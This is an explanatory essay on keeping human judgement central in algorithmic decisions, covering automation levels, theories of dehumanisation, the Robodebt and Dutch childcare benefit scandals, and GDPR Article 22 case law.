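# Keeping humans at the centre of algorithmic decisions, and the risk of dehumanisation

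## What it means to inform human judgement instead of replacing it

Algorithmic decision-making is any process in which a computed output settles or shapes a decision about a person. Banks use it to grant loans, welfare agencies to calculate debts, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and hospitals to read scans. Some of these decisions are solely automated, meaning that no person has any meaningful part in the outcome. In others, the software supplies information, a prediction or advice, and a person then decides, which is usually called decision support. The advice is often a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely a person is to do or suffer something.

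People often conflate two ideas when they argue about algorithmic decision systems. The first is that these systems should be designed to give human decision-makers fuller, clearer and earlier information, and leave the judging to them. The second is a moral concern that automated decisions dehumanise people. To dehumanise people is to treat or regard them as less than fully human, for example as objects, numbers or mere cases.

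Someone can accept the design claim without caring about dignity. A head of lending might keep loan officers in charge only because they catch mistakes that the software misses, and would dismiss them if that stopped being true. The moral concern can also remain when a system follows the design claim fully. Van der Gun and Guest (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the medical writer Karches's example of the electronic health record, which helps doctors with diagnosis but leaves the decision to them. The advice now comes from groups of patients with similar demographic data, and Karches finds this depersonalising, unlike the use of a stethoscope, which brings the doctor closer to the patient's body. A system can replace human judgement without insulting anyone, as when a program renews parking permits.

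### One loan application, four stages

Software can take over part of a decision and leave the rest to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a course of action, and carrying that action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Sheridan and William Verplank had already drawn up a ten-step scale for the selecting stage. At the lowest step, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it proposes one option and executes it if the person approves. One step higher, the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer acts. At the top, the computer acts with no human say.

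A self-employed electrician asks a bank for 15,000 euros to replace her van. A loan officer could gather information by asking for her accounts and meeting her, or software could pull twelve months of transactions and her credit file in a few seconds. The officer could then read the papers and judge her prospects, or a statistical model could turn the data into a risk score, such as a 12 per cent chance that she defaults within two years. People and software can share the decision itself in more ways. The officer could weigh the score against everything else, the software could recommend a refusal and wait for his approval, or it could automatically refuse everyone who scores above 10 per cent. A person or a program then sends the letter or the money, and few applicants care which.

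In these terms, the design claim is that we should automate the gathering and analysis of information as far as that helps, but leave the choice to someone with discretion, which is the authority to depart from the usual outcome because of the facts of a case. If the officer lends to the electrician despite a recommendation to refuse, his decision is called an override.

The stages affect one another, though. Suppose the electrician broke her wrist in March and earned nothing for three months. Her transactions show the gap in income but not the reason for it. An officer who works from that file is judging her on information that software has already selected, and the 12 per cent figure doesn't account for the injury either. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as when an officer who used to interview applicants now reads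 screens. Full automation still involves human judgement, because somebody at the bank chose the 10 per cent cut-off. But that person was making a judgement about thousands of strangers at once, and nobody considered the electrician's case individually.

### Complete, understandable and timely

Complete information means every fact that could change this decision, including the facts in the applicant's favour, together with a clear sign of what is missing. The electrician's file would therefore have to mention her wrist, and probably the only way to learn about it is to ask her. Statistical systems tend to miss such facts because of how they are built. As van der Gun and Guest point out, a system can compare items only after someone has reduced the world to its "interesting parts". Nobody building a model from the records of many borrowers would think to include data about their wrists.

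A score is understandable if the officer can explain in his own words what event it predicts, over what period, which facts pushed it up, and how often scores like it turn out wrong. He can't do that if all he sees is "12 per cent". The electrician also needs an explanation, which may have to be different from his. Without it she has little contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed.

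Information is timely if it arrives before the decision takes effect and leaves enough time to use it. A score is useless if it reaches the officer after the refusal letter has gone, and a forty-page report is nearly useless if the officer has two minutes to read it. These qualities are hard to combine, because more facts take longer to read and a simpler display leaves facts out. Whoever designs the screen has to decide how much to show, and that decision influences the officer's judgement before the officer begins.

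### From Licklider to Guest

The demand for timely information is as old as the design claim. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computers of the day. The commander formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week the computer runs for less than six minutes and prints twenty feet of numbers. These arrive long after the battle has ended, and they only suggest a tactic for someone to simulate.

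Licklider, an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then saw the answer in a few seconds. From this he drew a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while machines searched, calculated and plotted in between. People would also handle very improbable situations like that of the electrician's wrist, which are rare individually but too common in total to neglect.

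Licklider admitted that his evidence was thin, since he was his only subject. A more serious limit is that his argument rests on effectiveness, so it could stop holding as machines improve. He conceded that they might eventually outdo the human brain at most of its functions. He expected fifteen years of partnership between people and machines before then, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Anyone who defends human judgement on these grounds has to keep checking that people still contribute something.

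Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, looked for reasons to keep human judgement that would still hold as computers improved. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. Deciding is a calculation that can be programmed. Choosing, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, is the product of judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes the passage where Weizenbaum applies this distinction to courts. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions, some of them perhaps correct, but argued that they do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He objected to the basis of the decisions, so better accuracy would not answer his objection.

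John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and took it to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this, saying he saw no way to limit how intelligent a computer might become. He argued instead that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence would remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a psychotherapy program if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" people too, and that he feared a machine's patients would learn to see themselves as mere objects. He offered no evidence for this prediction. His view is easier to accept for a therapist or a judge than for a lender, since calculation is much of what people want from a lender.

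Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use machines, turned the design claim into a set of proposals. His essay *Human-Centered AI*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, recalls his public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of MIT, who favoured software agents that take the initiative for their users. Shneiderman wanted users to understand and control their devices. He prefers the phrase "Humans in the group; computers in the loop" to the more usual "human in the loop". He asks for displays rich in information, explanations that designers build in from the start, and activity logs like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.

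Shneiderman argues that machines lack common sense, and he cites failures such as Google Flu Trends, a project that predicted outbreaks from web searches until people's search habits and Google's own algorithms changed. This argument weakens as machines improve, and he does not compare these failures with the record of people doing the same jobs. He also makes an argument that holds however capable the tools become: people are responsible for the outcome, so they must be able to anticipate what their tools will do.

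Shneiderman treats replacement as something to avoid, whereas the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest treats it as neutral. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) counts as AI any relationship in which an artefact appears to perform human cognitive labour. She sorts these relationships into displacement, which is harmful, enhancement, which is beneficial, and replacement, though the categories can overlap. In the 2025 preprint, Guest links them to skill: people typically lose abilities through displacement, gain them through enhancement and keep the same ones under replacement. Learning the abacus, for example, improves mental arithmetic. Giving a calculator to a child who cannot yet add is displacement, because the child avoids learning. For an adult who can already add, Guest calls the calculator likely enhancement in one passage of the preprint and replacement in a table. This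 inconsistency is instructive because the right label depends on how the tool affects particular people's abilities, which someone has to investigate.

At the bank, software that adds up columns for an experienced officer replaces a chore. A display that alerts him to a three-month gap in income, prompting him to phone the electrician, enhances his work. A trainee who has only ever read scores may never learn to assess a borrower. This is displacement, and the same software may well cause it. We can use the four stages to identify who makes the choice, and Guest's distinction to ask whether that person still has the competence to make it.

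### Three meanings of dehumanisation

The German sociologist Max Weber used the word "dehumanized" partly as praise. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe his ideal type as a hierarchy of professional officials who follow rules, act impersonally and hold their posts on merit. In *Bureaucracy* (1925), published after his death, Weber wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly "the more it is 'dehumanized'", by which he meant that it excludes love, hatred and all other incalculable feelings from official business. A loan officer who follows the rules cannot refuse an applicant because of her accent or approve his cousin as a favour. Weber also saw the danger, and its best-known expression is still the "iron cage" of rational organisation, an image from the English translation of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*.

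The meaning that comes from Immanuel Kant does not involve praise. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because using someone as a means is not always wrong. The bank uses the electrician to earn interest and she uses the bank to buy a van, and neither wrongs the other. On a common reading, the wrong begins when the bank fails to treat her as someone who has her own purposes and can give reasons and ask for them. Refusing to hear about the wrist might be an example. Philosophers disagree over whether an automated refusal wrongs her in this way even when the prediction behind it is accurate.

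The psychologist Nick Haslam's 2006 account of dehumanisation concerns how people perceive one another. In van der Gun and Guest's summary, dehumanisation takes two forms. The animalistic form denies that certain people are equal or capable of reason, and it serves to justify cruelty towards them. The mechanistic form likens people to machines, denying their aliveness, emotion and agency. It can occur without malice and tends to go unnoticed, and Haslam connects it with technology and the pursuit of efficiency. The complaint "I was just a number to them" fits the mechanistic form.

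These senses do not always occur together. An officer who applies one rule impersonally to everybody, but explains it to the electrician and listens to her objections, dehumanises her in Weber's sense without wronging her in Kant's. Another officer can approve her loan while privately regarding her as an animal. Since software perceives nobody, dehumanisation in Haslam's sense has to take place in people. The officer may come to see only scores, or the applicant may come to see herself as a score. Van der Gun and Guest therefore look for harm to a system's users as well as to the people they use it on. Fink and Morozova (2026), in *What It Means to Be Human in the Automated State*, likewise ask where automation displaces the human for both administrators and citizens.

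Dehumanisation does not require a computer. Weizenbaum held that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them, and in his reply to McCarthy he used surgeons as an example. After years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, he wrote, many surgeons come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He acknowledged that surgeons need some distance to use the scalpel at all. The fair comparison for an automated loan decision is therefore with the bank's actual officers on a busy afternoon, not with an ideal listener.

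### Approval without judgement

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor, correct or stop an automated system. It can fail in two ways that look alike from outside. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a loan officer reads a hospital letter about the applicant's wrist but still refuses the loan because the risk score is high. Rubber-stamping is formal approval without real consideration of the case, as when he clicks "confirm" without opening the file. A better display or some training might help an officer who trusts the score too much, but neither will do much for one whose employer allows him thirty seconds per applicant. Licklider described similar systems, which engineers had meant to make fully automatic but could not, and wrote that the people who remained in them were there "more to help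 than to be helped". Rubber-stamping also matters in law, because European restrictions on solely automated decisions depend on whether a person took a meaningful part.

To tell which failure is present, if any, it is useful to know whether the officer's overrides fall on the cases that the software got wrong. Counting the overrides won't show this, because an officer who never overrides the software may be inattentive or may be getting good recommendations, and one who overrides it every day may be correcting errors or adding them. If overrides fall on the software's errors often enough, the officer and the software together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. Licklider's version of the design claim depends on complementarity, unlike Weizenbaum's.

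## Welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

When tax records suggested that a person on benefits had earned more than they had declared, an officer at Australia's Department of Human Services used to read the file, contact the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, require the employer to supply exact pay records. The department handled about 20,000 of these cases a year, choosing the ones where an overpayment looked most likely. Between 2015 and 2019 it replaced most of this work with an automated process that became known as Robodebt.

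The main account of what followed comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The inquiry's overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In the Netherlands, the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, but officials there did review the files that software had selected.

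### From a year's pay to a debt

Robodebt's software compared the annual pay that employers had reported to the Tax Office with the income each person had declared to the department. Where the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the pay equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, a method called income averaging. In any fortnight where the averaged pay was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the total, to which it could add a 10 per cent penalty, and collected the money by taking it from current benefits or tax refunds, or by using debt collectors.

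This method required only division, not artificial intelligence. But it conflicted with the Social Security Act 1991, which bases a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight. That rule is meant to help people in the weeks when they have little or no money.

Suppose a kitchen hand earns A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December. Her restaurant then closes, and for the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She correctly declares no earnings while on the benefit. Her pay for the tax year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averaging spreads over all 26 fortnights.

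| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | no claim | A$100 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

On pay of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would lose 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 of her benefit. Although she owes nothing, her calculated debt over 13 fortnights is A$5,850, and the penalty would raise it to A$6,435.

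Averaging also understates her pay from July to December, but she wasn't claiming then, so the errors don't cancel out. If the restaurant had reported that her job ended in December, the software would have divided her pay by 13 instead of 26 and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the tax year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method suited students particularly badly because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

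### Who had to prove what

An officer could have asked the kitchen hand when her job ended and had the answer in a minute. Under Robodebt, she had to disprove the debt herself. The department asked people about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although it had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers, including hers, had gone out of business. If she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, she still got the debt, and nobody had warned her that her answer would lead to one. According to the Commission's overview, the department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It also told its officers to direct people to the website.

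Many people never saw the letter, because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. Only about 40 per cent made contact during the 2015 trials, so the department could have predicted that averaging would be the usual outcome. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who went through the online process. Carney (2018), a law professor and former member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, argued that in practice the agency still had to establish that a debt existed and how large it was.

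Software now handled all four stages of a decision, gathering the information, analysing it, deciding on a debt and sending the notice. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that this phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". The notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not check it either.

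### Debts, deaths and warnings

In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people each week as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By Christmas the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and some people had first heard of theirs from a debt collector. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother.

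The Australian government made unlawful claims of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment on the latest compensation. It collected roughly A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The judge also refers to "many documented cases" of people whose deaths were connected with the debts. The Commission's inquiry linked the scheme to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

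Some recipients really had been overpaid. Irregular earnings are difficult to declare every fortnight, and people make mistakes. The Commission thought the scheme treated these recipients unreasonably too, since they could not find out what they owed or why. Nobody knows how many of their debts were smaller than the cost of collecting them.

The software worked as officials had designed it, and several people had told them the design was wrong. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that Cabinet approved the next month did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not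 permissible, but the department never had it finalised. Tribunal members kept setting averaged debts aside, but the department corrected only those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. It stopped raising debts on averaged pay alone only in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised against the government's position.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The latter's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates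 complaints about government, during his 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The Ombudsman's report found the scheme lawful, and ministers cited it for years. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who as social services minister had approved further work on the plan.

The NACC referred nobody for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that such bodies can compel people to answer questions, which helps establish what happened, but a criminal court cannot use the answers against them.

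The government had begun refunding and cancelling averaged debts in 2020, and it paid A$112 million to settle an initial class action. Documents the Royal Commission uncovered then supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People who lost money to a wholly averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became psychiatrically ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them can also claim.

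According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the law firm running the scheme expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027. It expects to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after Robodebt ended. Claimants can now have someone look at their own circumstances, but those who want this will wait longer to be paid.

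### A score without a reason

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to 96 per cent for some low-income families. It pays in advance and works out the final entitlement later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the benefit, adopted a risk classification model to find applications likely to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked from an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and from government and parliamentary documents.

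The tax authorities developed the model by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. It gave each new application points on several dozen risk factors and added them up into a risk score, which was higher the more the application resembled earlier incorrect ones. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning it adjusted to new data without a programmer specifying each change. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for manual review and immediately stopped the family's payments. The official received no explanation of why the score was high.

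One risk factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that the model still separated people by nationality, even if it treated all foreigners alike. Amnesty seems right, since an applicant from Ghana scored higher than an otherwise identical Dutch applicant.

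A model that learns from past cases can also make such a bias worse. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes how police who watch one neighbourhood more closely record more crime there, so a model trained on those records can overestimate the neighbourhood's crime rate. The same could happen with benefits if officials look for errors mostly in the files a model has flagged.

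A high score with no explanation probably gave an official little to act on. It meant that the file resembled others that had contained mistakes, but the official couldn't tell from it whether to check the income, the childcare hours or the signatures. The natural response is to search the whole file. Minor slips are common in paperwork of this kind, so a thorough search will often find one, which then appears to confirm the score. An official may work conscientiously and still add very little judgement. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do better, and the Dutch officials lacked at least the context.

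The parents knew even less than the officials. The authorities asked them for more proof that they were entitled to the benefit, but often would not say which document was missing or which figure looked wrong. The officials could not have explained the score even if they had wanted to, which made it hard for them to review decisions properly and for parents to challenge them.

### All or nothing

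A high score would have done much less damage if a small mistake had led to a small correction. Suppose a low-income mother has childcare costs of €15,000. The state pays 96 per cent, or €14,400, and she must pay the other €600, but she manages only €400. Recalculating her benefit on the €14,800 actually paid would give €14,208, so she would owe €192. But the tax authorities treated an incomplete contribution, or a missing signature on the childcare contract, as grounds for reclaiming the whole benefit, which in her case is €14,400. A high-income family that made the same mistake would owe about €5,000, because it had received less.

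Dutch officials could label a parent a fraudster over any error, however minor. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking for either, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. They used this threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. This crude rule was separate from the self-learning model. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself out of the money it recovered, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were correct.

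Families lost their homes, and some broke up under the strain. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the government had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

The Dutch parliament's inquiries also looked far beyond the software. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), appeared in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned over the affair a month later. The committee criticised parliament for passing laws that left little room for individual circumstances, the tax authorities for enforcing them, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh approach for years. The highest of these courts had abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019 without any change to the statute, which suggests that the law had never strictly required it. A second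 committee examined anti-fraud policy more widely and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. It concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all failed, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

### Was it the law or the automation?

Australia removed the human check, while the Netherlands kept one but gave officials too little information to do it well. Both cases seem to count against automated decisions. A common reply is that bad law caused the harm and the computers only applied it.

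This reply is partly wrong about Australia, because the law was good. The Social Security Act required officials to look at actual fortnightly earnings, and they broke it. The reply is right that a clerk with a pencil could have done the averaging. In 2015 the department ran a version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases, and they too relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a person did not respond. When the online system later failed, the department took on large numbers of temporary workers, and the averaging went on until 2019. Officers were therefore present for part of the scheme but did not prevent the false debts. Under the earlier system, they had protected people because they had to look for evidence before raising a debt and could get it from employers.

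Automation still made a large difference, mainly by lowering costs. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which officers would have needed 43 years to review at 20,000 a year. The number of officers had therefore limited how many debts the department could pursue, though nobody had intended it to. The government could have hired more people, but the savings it expected depended on keeping human involvement to a minimum. The Royal Commission concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That seems a fair judgement, because although the unlawful rule was what made each debt wrong, automation made it cheap to send debts to hundreds of thousands of people.

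Tribunal members had some independence and could use their own judgement. They looked at individual debts, saw that averaging proved nothing about actual income, and set the debts aside. But they could help only the people who appealed. Carney reports that the tribunal received 4,354 debt cases in 2016–17, up from 3,387 the year before. The Ombudsman had reported that the department expected to make about 783,000 interventions that same year. Some appeals were still to come, but an appeal is a poor substitute for checking the evidence before sending the demand.

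The Dutch case supports the reply more strongly. If the authorities had picked files at random, all-or-nothing recovery would still have ruined families over missing signatures. The model affected which families were ruined, and it exposed people without Dutch citizenship to more suspicion. Removing the model might therefore have spread the harm more evenly without reducing it much, whereas proportionate recovery would have prevented much of it.

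The officials were not a reliable defence against the model's bias either. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials searched the database themselves for applicants of that nationality, and the authorities investigated all 6,047. If officials had seen the reason for each score, a fair-minded one could have objected to the use of citizenship, but others might have agreed with it. A legal right to human intervention would also have done little for a parent whose file an official was already reading.

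### How officials saw the people

Both cases raise the moral concern about dehumanisation, though the concern is not always about the software. The Royal Commission said Robodebt exemplified a view of welfare that treats recipients as "an entry on the debit side of the Budget". It also wrote that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". This comes close to what Kant meant by treating a person merely as a means, since the scheme put people through distress to produce savings and gave them little chance to be heard. Weber's praise for impersonal administration does not justify the scheme, because he had in mind officials who follow the rules, which Robodebt's officials did not do.

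In the Netherlands, some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The phrase fits Haslam's animalistic form of dehumanisation, and people came up with it without using a risk score. Automation can make it easier to overlook a person, but an official who already despises an applicant will not necessarily treat her better after reading her file more closely.

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and publication of the underlying rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. With these measures, the kitchen hand could have seen that her pay had been divided by 26. The Australian Government responded by promising to put humans "back at the centre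 of human services". Amnesty asked the Dutch government to ban the use of nationality or ethnicity to score people for possible fraud, and to end the use of opaque models in fraud detection. Amnesty International (2026) has since examined similar profiling in Denmark's benefit fraud investigations and France's residence permit system.

Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the Australian reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Holmes had written in her preface that, on the evidence before her, welfare fraud was minuscule, yet ministers of both main parties had talked for years as if it were common. She thought that whether the public service was strong enough to refuse another Robodebt would depend on the government of the day, and that politicians would have to stop setting taxpayers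 against people on benefits.

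## Europe's right not to be judged by a machine alone

The Dutch parents already had a legal right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, but it did little for those whose files an official had read. The right is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It is probably the best-known attempt to turn the worry about dehumanisation into an enforceable rule. EU lawmakers are debating whether to relax it.

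### The "data shadow"

In 1974 Le Monde revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identification number. The outcry led to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces Article 22 to this law. The law's opening article required computing to serve every citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights or privacy. Judges could not base a ruling that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

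The European Commission took up the idea when it drafted a data protection directive in 1990. It reasoned that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose their influence over an institution that judges them on their "data shadow" alone. In a revised draft two years later, the Commission also argued that software's results look objective, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

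These reasons have different implications. People's interest in taking part in decisions about them concerns their standing, and it holds even if the software is always right. The warning that results can look objective is an early description of automation bias, and it counts against relying on a human reviewer, who may defer to the software. Yet Article 15 of the directive, which the EU adopted on 24 October 1995, covered only decisions based solely on automated processing.

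The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, carried the rule over as Article 22. Recital 71, a non-binding introductory passage that helps explain the law, calls for sound statistical methods, the correction of errors and protection against discriminatory effects. It also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision. Article 22 omits this right, and lawyers argued for years over whether it existed.

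### The test and its exceptions

Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The boundary of "similarly significant" is less clear, but recital 71 gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. Most targeted advertising falls outside the rule.

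An organisation can still take such a decision on one of three grounds:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must itself provide the safeguards, so how well benefit claimants are protected depends heavily on what their parliament writes into it. Automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

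The word "solely" would be easy to evade if any human click counted as involvement, so in 2017 the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published guidelines requiring human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch officials who saw a high score but not the reasons for it would have struggled to meet the last condition.

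The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, although its wording gives people a "right". Under that reading, a bank that refuses applicants automatically without a valid ground breaks the law from the first refusal, even if nobody complains. If Article 22 gives only a right to object, the refusals stand until somebody invokes it.

The guidelines also set a strict test for "necessary". An automated decision isn't necessary for a contract if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The guidelines accept that volume can justify automation. For example, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to produce a shortlist. They don't specify how many applications are enough.

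### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept secret how much each factor counted. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

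That argument would have left the applicant unable to get an explanation from either company. The bank generally would not know how the score was calculated, and the bureau, which did know, had not refused the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

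The judgment makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by putting a person nominally in charge. A loan officer who nearly always follows the bureau's score may believe he is deciding, but the bureau has still made an automated decision about the applicant. But the Court did not say how much a lender must rely on the score for that reliance to count as "strongly", and counting how often lenders depart from the score can't show whether they are using their own judgement.

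### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know why. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025.

The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo reports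 that an Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

This kind of explanation would have helped the electrician who wanted €15,000 for a van. The bank could have told her that its model had counted three months without income, and that with her usual earnings in those months her risk score would have been 7 per cent instead of 12. She would have known that the gap in income mattered and that she should mention her broken wrist. She still wouldn't have known whether the model accurately predicts what borrowers do after an injury.

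### The electrician's refusal under Article 22

Her rights depend on how the bank reached its decision, which she can't see from the refusal letter.

| How the bank decides | Does Article 22 apply? | Whom she can ask about the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Its software refuses everyone above 10 per cent | Yes | The bank |
| An officer clicks "confirm" without opening the file | Yes, because the review is only a token | The bank |
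| An officer almost always follows a credit bureau's score | Yes, to the bureau's score | The bureau |
| An officer reads the file, phones her and then refuses | No | Nobody, under this rule |

If the software refused her, the bank must first show that it had a legal ground for deciding automatically. A bank that handles a dozen van loans a month can hardly claim, under the authorities' strict reading, that it needed software to refuse her, because an officer could have read her file. A bank with tens of thousands of online applications has a better case. Consent is also hard to rely on, because it must be freely given, and an applicant who can't get a loan without consenting has little choice.

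If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, she can ask for an officer, tell him about the wrist and contest the refusal. The officer must be able to reverse the decision, but he doesn't have to lend. Her injury is health data, so software could have taken it into account only under the stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as her consent, which she would probably have given if asked.

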